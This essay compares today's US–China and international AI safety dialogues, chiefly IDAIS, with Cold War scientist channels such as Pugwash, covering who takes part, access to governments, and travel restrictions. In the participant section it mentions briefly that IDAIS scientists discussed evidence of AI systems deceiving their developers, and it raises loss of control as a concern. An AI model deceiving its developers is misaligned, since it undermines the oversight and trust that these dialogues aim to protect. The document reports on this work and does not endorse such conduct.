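# AI safety expert networks and Cold War scientist channels compared: trust, access and readiness for a crisis

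## What scientist channels are and how they can be compared

A scientist channel is a repeated, unofficial contact between scientists of rival states through which technical ideas can reach governments. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash), where American, Soviet and other scientists began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Since about 2019, specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) from China, the United States and other countries have set up similar contacts. They discuss how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and what governments and companies might do about it. Several writers have suggested that these newer contacts could do for AI what Pugwash did for nuclear arms. Whether they could depends on what Pugwash did, which historians have not settled, and on which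 period is used for comparison, since the group changed a great deal in its first fifteen years.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, whose delegates speak for their states and can commit them. Participants in Track II have no such authority. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) defines Track II as informal, unofficial contact between private citizens or groups. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some participants are serving officials attending in a private capacity.

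Official (Track I) talks on AI between the United States and China have produced little so far. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that a government meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that Presidents Trump and Xi ended a September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

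In practice, the labels can overlap. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for its first sixteen years, insisted that its scientists came "representing nobody but ourselves". This was roughly true of the Western scientists. But according to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the Soviet bloc states and China picked participants they considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. The same conversation could therefore be Track II for a British physicist and close to Track 1.5 for a Soviet one. Kraft and Sachse think this difference was part of what made Pugwash useful, because it gave Western governments insight into the Kremlin.

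### How Pugwash began

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, was much more powerful than its designers expected. Radioactive fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of the crew died. The accident made fallout a worldwide public issue. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) treat it as the immediate background to what followed.

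On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which he, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had signed. Nine of the eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, and only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc. The manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt, and appealed to scientists to "assemble in conference".

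Arranging the conference took two years. Russell, a firm anti-communist, worked on it with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, an open communist who led the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Russell insisted on keeping the meeting separate from the Federation and every other organization because any hint of leftism would have destroyed its credibility in the West. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, paid for the meeting and hosted it at his estate in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union. They agreed that their aims were to influence governments, keep scientists in communication with each other, and educate the public. A five-member Continuing Committee, which included the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, took charge of later meetings and decided whom to invite.

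Other Cold War channels were narrower. The Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group grew out of Pugwash in the 1960s and let a small group from the two superpowers talk without participants from other countries. The US National Academy of Sciences created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980, and CISAC met regularly with a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy. The Committee of Soviet Scientists, which the physicist Evgeny Velikhov led from 1983, produced its own studies of topics such as missile defence and discussed them with American colleagues.

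### Today's networks

The newer bodies differ from each other more than the Cold War ones did, and "expert network" is a loose name for all of them. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) look most like Pugwash. They bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who publish signed statements. The scientists met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024.

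The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security. It is closer to the Disarmament Study Group because it involves two countries and has a policy agenda. Such contacts can last for years. By the time of *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast interview, its guest R. David Edelman had spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security.

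The International AI Safety Report is a periodic written review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel, but the independent experts kept full discretion over the content.

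AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States founded the first ones in 2023, and several institutes have since changed their names. China's counterpart is CnAISDA, whose leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Yao also takes part in IDAIS, so one person can belong to both an unofficial dialogue and a state-backed body.

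Governments commissioned both the Report and the institutes, so neither has a close Cold War equivalent among the channels above. Whether a safety institute can get its own government to listen is a different question from whether Pugwash could, because Pugwash started outside government and had to gain access.

### Calls for a new Pugwash

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former US State Department official, and Fadi Chehadé, former head of the body that coordinates internet domain names, published the article "AI's Pugwash Moment" in July 2023. Carnegie Council's *AI's Pugwash Moment* (2023), a short notice of the article, says they singled out the Council's own Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative as a leading project in the push for AI governance.

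The following year, Gardels compared Pugwash with IDAIS in the *Noema* article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. He credits Pugwash with influencing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions against biological and chemical weapons. He presents IDAIS as a similarly urgent exchange across a geopolitical divide, and argues that only disinterested scientists who know the technology first-hand have the moral authority to slow down the companies building it. Gardels has a personal connection to IDAIS, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting he was writing about.

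Pugwash probably contributed to some of these treaties, but the size of its contribution is much less certain than the *Noema* list implies. Anyone who uses that list to argue for a new Pugwash is relying on its most generous reading. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Dialogue Across Divides*, a sympathetic history, give an even longer list, which adds the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But they say only that Pugwash "played useful background roles" and helped prepare the ground, and they call its impact on world politics modest. Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and that it may also have influenced policy directly. Kraft and Sachse are even more cautious, and ask whether an off-the-record chat should count as influence at all if someone relays it to a third party and it later comes up among senior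 policymakers.

The old Pugwash has also taken up AI. In July 2026 it gathered 20 specialists for its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, where one of the four agenda items was what arms control experience could offer AI governance. It then helped to organise a larger meeting at Castel Gandolfo with Nobel laureates, nuclear policy experts, religious leaders and people from the AI industry (Pugwash, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, 2026).

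### Trust, access, credibility and readiness

Praise for Pugwash tends to run several different achievements together: the scientists got on, leaders listened, treaties followed. It helps to take them apart.

*Trust* is the willingness to rely on what the other side's participants say when one cannot fully check it. Acting on an unverified statement is a better sign of trust than friendly dinners, which are poor evidence of it. For example, a scientist might change a planned experiment because a colleague from the rival state warned of a danger.

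*Access* is the ability to put an idea before someone who can decide on it. One can measure it by counting the people who pass the idea along and the days or months it takes to arrive. At a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, a small group of French, American and Soviet scientists worked out a formula for halting the escalation in Vietnam. Two French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and Henry Kissinger was the American contact, as Christiansen and Simonen recount. The formula therefore had to pass through very few people to reach either government.

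*Credibility* is the weight a government gives to what its own or the other side's experts report. It can be judged by whether the government responds with substantial action, such as sending a senior adviser to the next meeting or rewriting a negotiating position. Heads of state sent messages of support to Pugwash conferences in the 1960s, which Kraft and colleagues read as a mark of its standing, but sending a message takes little effort. The US and British governments also began to send people close to power, including Kissinger and the science adviser Jerome Wiesner, which is probably stronger evidence. Even this is ambiguous, since a government may send someone mainly to find out what the others are saying.

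*Readiness* means having a ready proposal, which is a written measure specific enough for governments to negotiate at once, with known supporters on both sides. The evidence for one is a text that states who must do what and above which threshold, signed by people from both countries. The 2024 IDAIS statement from Venice meets about half of this standard. Chinese and Western scientists back it, and they recommend "early-warning thresholds" for dangerous AI capabilities but do not propose where to set them.

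A channel can have some of these qualities without the others, as an invented case shows. Suppose that five American and five Chinese engineers have met twice a year for four years to discuss how AI systems fail. One of the Chinese engineers mentions an unpublished fault in her company's safety tests. An American takes her word for it, spends a month checking his own tests and finds the same fault. The group has trust but lacks access. It writes a memo, which sits in a university liaison office for five months because none of the ten knows anyone in government. The next year a member joins a presidential advisory board and hands the memo to the national security adviser within a week. The group now has access but lacks credibility, because the adviser's staff think it is naive about its Chinese hosts and file the memo unread. If they had read it, they would have found a description of the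 fault but no proposal for what the two governments should do.

### Two biases, and the problem of age

People remember successes better than failures. Much of what circulates about Pugwash comes from people who took part, and Kraft and Sachse note that these accounts dwell on what the participants saw as its achievements. Christiansen and Simonen wrote their book partly to save a history that survived mainly in the memories of ageing members. One of their footnotes reports, second-hand, Mikhail Gorbachev's remark that four or five key architects of perestroika, his reform programme, had attended Pugwash meetings. The Vietnam contacts of 1967 are a good test of whether memory favours success. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary at the time, later credited them with preparing the ground for negotiations, but the channel closed that October with no talks agreed, and formal talks opened only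 in May 1968.

Choosing Pugwash as the model involves the same kind of selection. Scientists in the United States and Britain organised in the 1940s to demand international control of nuclear weapons and prevent an arms race. They achieved neither, and nobody proposes reviving one of their groups, the British Atomic Scientists Association, today.

The other bias comes from the written record. Historians can read Pugwash correspondence and some government files, whereas today's dialogues are confidential and their participants still have working relationships to protect. An AI dialogue that has changed a minister's mind may therefore look from outside as if it has achieved nothing. The Cold War record is also incomplete, because many nuclear documents remain classified and, according to Kraft and Sachse, Pugwash's leaders preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone. A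 lack of recorded influence is therefore weak evidence of failure in either period, and weaker for the present one.

A fair comparison depends on the age of the channels as much as on the evidence. In its third year, 1959–60, Pugwash ran on what Rotblat called a "shoestring" budget. It had just broken with Eaton, its first patron, because the American public had come to see his anti-war campaigning as pro-Soviet, and officials in Washington and London were still suspicious of it. According to Kraft and Sachse, Western governments' attitude to Pugwash changed with the Moscow conference of 1960. By its fifteenth year, 1971–72, Pugwash had some thirty national groups, and the science academies of host countries had taken over much of the cost of its conferences. Most of the treaties that admirers cite date from after Pugwash was established or from the years when it was becoming so.

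IDAIS first met in 2023, so in late 2026 it is about as old as Pugwash was at the time of the Moscow conference. It would be unfair to compare its record with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which came fifteen years after the first Pugwash meeting. Even comparing the two networks at the same age is imprecise, because AI systems change much faster than nuclear arsenals did, and a network that needs fifteen years to be listened to may be too late to matter.

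## Who takes part

Much of what a dialogue can achieve depends on whom its organisers invite. Participants need to know the subject, be free to discuss it, and have access to officials who will listen to them. Those with the most access tend to be the least free to speak. A serving official can take an idea straight to a minister but will usually keep to an agreed position in meetings, while a retired professor can speculate freely but may have no one in government to tell afterwards.

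### The Cold War table

The founders of Pugwash wanted eminent scientists, and in 1957 many of the most eminent physicists in the United States and Britain had worked on nuclear weapons. Rotblat and Leo Szilard, who both came to the first meeting, had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Soviet participants were typically senior members of the Academy of Sciences with the party's approval. Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet group in the early years, was also one of the Academy's top administrators. One participant, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan of Peking University, was Chinese.

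The meetings grew from 22 people in 1957 to about 70 at the third conference, in Austria in September 1958. They also gained closer ties to government. Two of the Americans at the Moscow conference of late 1960 were working in the White House within about two months: Jerome Wiesner as President Kennedy's science adviser and the economist Walt Rostow as deputy national security adviser.

The groups that involved only the two superpowers were smaller and more selective. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had served on the President's Science Advisory Committee, led the American side of the Disarmament Study Group. Kissinger took part before he went to the White House. CISAC's members included Wolfgang Panofsky, who had advised presidents since Eisenhower, and Richard Garwin, who had designed the device for the first full hydrogen bomb test. Velikhov, their main counterpart in the 1980s, was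 a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

The best-known participants had first-hand knowledge of the weapons, and several could get their governments to listen. Few industrialists took part, but this probably did little harm, because companies made warheads and missiles on government orders.

### The five IDAIS meetings

Four computer scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

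CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists CHAI, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation as partners for that meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, now supports the series. According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI.

| Meeting | Dates | Venue | Size or named participants |
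|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park | 19 signatories |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | 25 signatories |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | 33 signatories |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Russell and Zhou Bowen, among others |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, among others |

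The Forum's partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou directs. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the Forum's partner in London was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

The signatory counts suggest meetings not much larger than the first Pugwash conference, though some signatories may not have attended and the Venice total includes four people from the Safe AI Forum. Chinese scientists began as a small minority, as Soviet scientists had in 1957. Four of the 19 signatories at Ditchley worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 13 of 25 later in Beijing and 12 of 33 in Venice.

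Eight people signed all of the first three statements, not counting Heide and FAR AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. The eight were the four conveners plus the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined in Beijing. So did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who signed again in Venice and Shanghai.

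A stable core like this can continue an argument from one year to the next, but it also makes the network narrower than it looks. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Russell and Zeng all appear in the author list of the 2026 International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, so when an IDAIS statement and the Report agree, they are not fully independent sources.

IDAIS members are well placed to judge experimental evidence, such as the evidence they discussed in Shanghai of AI systems deceiving their developers. Fewer of them could say how a ministry would react to a warning. The organisers have tried to make up for this by adding meetings with outsiders. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and in Venice to policymakers including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

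### The US–China dialogues

Former officials play a much larger part in the talks between the United States and China. Two American participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in about 2019, used to work in government: Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman. A leading Chinese participant, Xiao Qian, is vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Edelman told Brookings that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, and that governments can disown whatever an unofficial group comes up with. He said such a group may have better ideas than official negotiators, but did not claim that it has better access.

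A more military group met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and another American participant, a former senior official who asked to remain anonymous. Participants in the series began discussing AI in about 2018 and had since worked on a shared definition of autonomous weapons, a voluntary code of conduct for using them, and standards for testing military AI.

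One of their exercises shows what people with military experience add. The participants played two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon kills a pilot from the other, and the weapon's owner explains that the algorithm went wrong. The group concluded that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this unless the owner had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. They then discussed how the other side could be confident that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. They also discussed how a country should investigate such an accident, while computer scientists might well have spent the same time on why the algorithm failed.

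The group was also close to both governments. The Americans met Pentagon officials before they left for Thailand and planned to report back afterwards. The former official recalled an argument with "a Chinese official" at an earlier meeting, and assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. If so, the talks were closer to Track 1.5 than their label suggests. The former official did not mind, reasoning that a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster.

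The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, runs a broader dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round was in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) names all 24 delegates, 16 Chinese and eight American. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the Americans. The others were two investors, an insurance executive, a consultant, a trade association's policy chief, a Stanford scholar and the Committee's president. The Chinese delegation included semiconductor specialists and scholars of AI governance.

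Nobody on either list worked for a leading AI developer. The delegates were reasonable choices for an agenda that ran from rare earths to 6G, but they were badly placed to discuss what goes on inside an AI laboratory. They seem to have recognized this themselves, as they recommended bringing AI companies into the dialogue and proposed a separate high-level dialogue on "loss of control" for leading labs and AI safety experts.

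Other think tanks run talks. Scott Singer, co-director of the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, convenes Track II dialogues, according to his biography on Carnegie's page for the report by Bengio and colleagues. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the IDAIS statement in Venice. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington includes AI in a wider dialogue on economics.

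The Chinese side depends heavily on Tsinghua. Xiao Qian of the Brookings dialogue was also a delegate to the National Committee's 2025 round, as was her colleague Liang Zheng. The director of their institute, Xue Lan, signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice. The institute therefore has people in at least three dialogues, and they can carry useful ideas from one group to another without anyone having to arrange it. But if the institute lost favour in Beijing, several channels would probably weaken at once.

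### How many dialogues there are

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, keeps a database of such talks. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability. For comparison, there were at least 40 dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone.

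Concordia counted each series as one dialogue, so IDAIS appears once, although it had met twice by then. Only dialogues focused on AI were included, so the total probably also leaves out broader ones where AI is only one agenda item.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that she had taken part in several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone. More dialogues would not by themselves mean wider participation, because the same people often turn up.

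### Who is missing

Concordia found that the participants in these dialogues were mainly foreign policy and military experts. There were fewer academic scientists, people from industry, and specialists in neighbouring fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. IDAIS has the opposite mix, with many scientists and nobody whose stated post is military on its first three lists of signatories. Its 2026 London meeting was about cyberattacks and biological misuse, though all four conveners are computer scientists.

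Military experience comes mostly from retired officers. Shanahan and Blair can explain how armed forces think and can still call former colleagues, but neither runs a current programme. Their knowledge of military AI will also go out of date quickly unless those colleagues keep them informed.

Serving US and Chinese officials are largely absent too, at least from the published lists. IDAIS signatories have included officials from elsewhere, such as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator and Karine Perset of the OECD. Governments can still use a dialogue without sending anyone who appears on a list. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the US National Security Council in 2022, when military talks between the two countries broke down. She told NPR that the administration used Track II dialogues to float ideas for restarting the talks, then negotiated the details in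 official channels.

The most important gap is the near-absence of staff from the leading American AI companies. Only one signed any of the first three IDAIS statements: Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, who signed in Venice. No one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed. More people signed from Chinese companies, and they were more senior. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, and the chief executive of the smaller company RealAI, Tian Tian. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice.

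Location explains part of the difference, since a Beijing executive can easily attend a two-day meeting in Beijing. Politics may explain more. In May 2026, Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* included a complaint that it had become "increasingly difficult" to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI.

### The private-ownership objection

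This gap underlies a serious argument against the whole comparison with Pugwash. Edelman, who otherwise likes the Cold War precedent, told Brookings that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a private-sector invention and that no state has a monopoly on it.

During the Cold War, governments owned the weapons, paid for the laboratories and classified the results. A physicist who advised the president could learn what the government knew, and a president who took the advice could order a test cancelled. With AI, companies train the models, decide when to release them and keep the records of what went wrong. The professors at an IDAIS meeting may not know what the most capable unreleased system can do, and the officials who read their statement may not either. Even if the professors persuade the officials, someone still has to persuade or compel the company.

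Company leaders also have little need for scientists to carry their messages. Executives from frontier AI companies sat at the leaders' table at the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In September 2026, American AI companies publicly called for a global agreement to slow the most advanced AI development. NPR reported that the call was poorly received in China, which suggests that companies' access to their own country's leaders does not make China's leaders willing to listen to them.

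Company staff seem to take part when the work is technical enough. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental body, published two standards for testing the security of generative AI and large language models. Concordia AI reports that the contributors and reviewers came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as from Baidu, Tencent, iFLYTEK and Ant Group, and that Ant Group employees wrote most of one standard.

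Similarly, more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Huawei, contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The document came out of a scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026 on which safety research should come first. Chinese developers also seem readier to talk than before. In September 2026 Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, pointed to recent public remarks on safety evaluation and responsible deployment by Tang Jie and by Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek.

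Cold War scientists also depended less on inside knowledge than the objection implies. Many participants had left weapons work years earlier, and those who still had secrets could not share them. Rotblat quit the Manhattan Project in 1944. A decade later he used fallout data from Japanese scientists to work out that the Castle Bravo bomb had drawn much of its energy from fission in its uranium casing, which the US government had not disclosed.

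Scientists outside the AI companies can do comparable investigations, particularly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. This gives both sides evidence they can discuss without revealing anything confidential. Such work does not help with a model that a company is still training or a failure it has not disclosed.

Governments also have some power over AI developers. Chinese rules require developers to register generative AI services with the authorities, and they had registered at least 117 products by the spring of 2024, according to Concordia AI. But a legal power is of limited use to an agency that cannot judge what it is regulating. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise what follows.

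These replies answer perhaps half of the objection. Outside scientists can learn enough about released models to discuss them usefully, and company researchers can fill in some of the rest. The problem of control remains, and it is worse on the American side. Bowman could tell his Chinese colleagues how a model behaves, but as a researcher he could not promise that Anthropic would delay a release. Zhang Peng, as chief executive, could have made that promise for Zhipu, but no American of his rank signed the statement with him.

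Commercial rivalry makes this harder to fix than it would have been in the Cold War, when American and Soviet physicists were not competing for customers. The Trump administration has accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own on the outputs, a practice called distillation, and has threatened sanctions. An American researcher who describes an unreleased model to a Chinese competitor therefore takes a commercial risk and possibly a legal one.

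Bringing more companies into IDAIS would also have a drawback. Gardels bases the group's moral authority on its scientists being disinterested, and executives with products to sell are not disinterested. This is a reason to keep IDAIS largely academic and hold a separate dialogue with the companies, roughly like the one on loss of control that the National Committee's delegates proposed in 2025. For such a dialogue to settle anything, the American companies would have to send people with the authority to delay a release.

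## Travel, visas and secrecy rules

In both periods, a scientist invited to a meeting abroad needed one government's permission to enter and often another's to leave, and had to obey secrecy laws during the discussions.

### Passports and exit permits before 1958

In the early 1950s the United States blocked some scientists from entering the country and others from leaving. The Internal Security Act of 1950, which Senator Pat McCarran sponsored, made it a crime for members of registered communist organisations to use an American passport. The State Department also refused passports to people whose travel it thought contrary to the national interest. In 1952 it refused one to the chemist Linus Pauling, who therefore missed a Royal Society discussion of protein structure in London. He had trouble travelling until the department let him go to Stockholm in 1954 to collect a Nobel Prize. In June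 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *Kent v. Dulles* that Congress had never authorised the department to withhold passports because of people's beliefs.

The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 barred foreign communists from entering unless the Attorney General granted a waiver. Officials applied it broadly. In 1954 they refused a visa to Paul Dirac, a British Nobel laureate who had often visited the Soviet Union and was due to spend a year at Princeton. The law also required fingerprints from most visitors, which the Soviet government considered an insult. Congress did not allow exceptions until 1957. Pugwash held its first six conferences in other countries and first met in the United States in September 1961, in Stowe, Vermont.

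A Soviet scientist who wanted to go abroad needed a reference from his institute, countersigned by its party secretary, followed by a security check and approval from a Central Committee commission. The state issued a passport for the trip and took it back afterwards. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, did not leave the country until 1988.

The party also controlled visits by foreigners. A file in Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) shows that approval could take about six months. The US National Academy of Sciences proposed talks on arms control in June and August 1980, and the Central Committee's Secretariat approved a visit by the American committee, CISAC, on 16 December. One advantage of the delay for the scientists was that the top of the government knew about the meeting before it took place, because extracts from the decision went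 to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, among others.

### Exchange by quota

On 27 January 1958 William Lacy, President Eisenhower's assistant for East–West exchanges, and the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchange. It did not need a Senate vote because it was an executive agreement rather than a treaty. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, two of its fourteen sections covered scholarly visits and academic mobility. They fixed the length of trips (from two weeks to a year), the size of delegations (three or four people for some medical visits) and the cities, which on the Soviet side were Moscow, Leningrad and Kiev.

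At Soviet request, the negotiators added a clause directing the two science academies to work out their own exchange (National Research Council, *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy*, 2004). The academies' presidents, Detlev Bronk and Alexander Nesmeyanov, launched it in 1959. *Physics Today* calls it the first, largest and longest-running academic exchange between a Western and an Eastern country.

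Exchanges were reciprocal, so each side sent roughly equal numbers of people. The 1958 agreement allowed 20 students each way in the first academic year and 30 in the second. Each side nominated people and the host decided whether and where to place them, knowing that if it refused someone, one of its own candidates would probably lose a place. Travel limits were reciprocal too. The Soviet Union had closed about a third of its land to foreigners, and in January 1955 the United States closed about 27 per cent of its own to Soviet citizens in response. An American physicist could therefore work at an institute in Moscow but could not go near a weapons laboratory, and a Soviet visitor faced similar limits.

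The number of people who travelled stayed small. Yale Richmond, a retired US diplomat who had worked on the exchanges, estimated that they brought about 50,000 Soviet citizens of all professions to the United States between 1958 and 1988, or fewer than 1,700 a year. Pugwash involved even fewer people. Kraft and Sachse report that some 430 scientists from all countries had attended at least one conference by 1967, or about 40 new people a year.

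Politics could disrupt visits even when an exchange agreement was in place. In the summer of 1960, during the trial of the American U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers, the Soviet government expelled six Western exchange participants, two of them American, and the Soviet academy postponed visits by Americans. The US and Soviet governments renegotiated the exchanges every two years, which gave them a regular chance to repair the damage, but recovery could be slow. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* finds that participation lagged about two years behind political events. The number of Americans taking part in 1971 was the second lowest on record, although détente had begun in 1969.

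### The suspension of 1980

In January 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled Sakharov from Moscow to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. Philip Handler, president of the US academy, called the Soviet moves "an act of deliberate bad will", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*. The academy's council then suspended all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. The first event affected was a conference on lasers, according to *Nature*'s *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*.

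Individual visits could continue. An academy official quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent* said the academy was neither encouraging nor discouraging scientists who already planned to go. Scientists who wanted to keep visiting argued that individual Soviet scientists had played no part in the exile, and that visits gave Americans a rare view of how Soviet research worked. Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, continued a ten-year-old joint programme, according to Physics Today (1980).

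Judging by the dates in the Soviet file, the suspension seems to have been narrower in practice than its wording. The American academy was proposing arms control talks in Moscow in June while it was still boycotting seminars on lasers. The exchange survived the worse years that followed. The Reagan Library's *U.S.-Soviet Relations*, a White House paper from 1983, records that Washington let its agreements on space, energy and science lapse in 1982, but it lists the academy exchange as still active.

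### Leaving China

Chinese AI specialists travelled fairly freely until recently. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travellers would give away secrets, or that the US would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips (Timsina, 2025). GZERO Media (2025) described the measures as warnings from officials in technology hubs rather than a formal ban.

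By May 2026 China had moved from giving travel advice to controlling travel. Bloomberg reported that people in advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval for any foreign trip (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Employers were collecting passports, a practice that had started at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Beijing had held the passports of some academics and state employees for years. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) points out that extending the controls to private firms was new. It was unclear whether seniority or role decided who was covered.

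In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？* that the requirement was not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. All these reports rely on anonymous sources, and no public text sets out the approval system.

A regulation from China's State Council, in force since 15 September 2026, allows ministries to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), includes two other provisions that matter to anyone organising a dialogue. Authorities need not tell a person about an exit ban if doing so could affect national security, and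 a Chinese host who writes a letter of invitation is responsible for its accuracy. Foreigners on China's countermeasures lists can also be refused entry.

Lawyers disagree more about how reassuring the wording is than about the wording itself. Song and Guan, of the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that the ban requires an actual violation and a person's job or employer is not enough. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* points out that this type of ban has no time limit, while most of the others last from six months to three years. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

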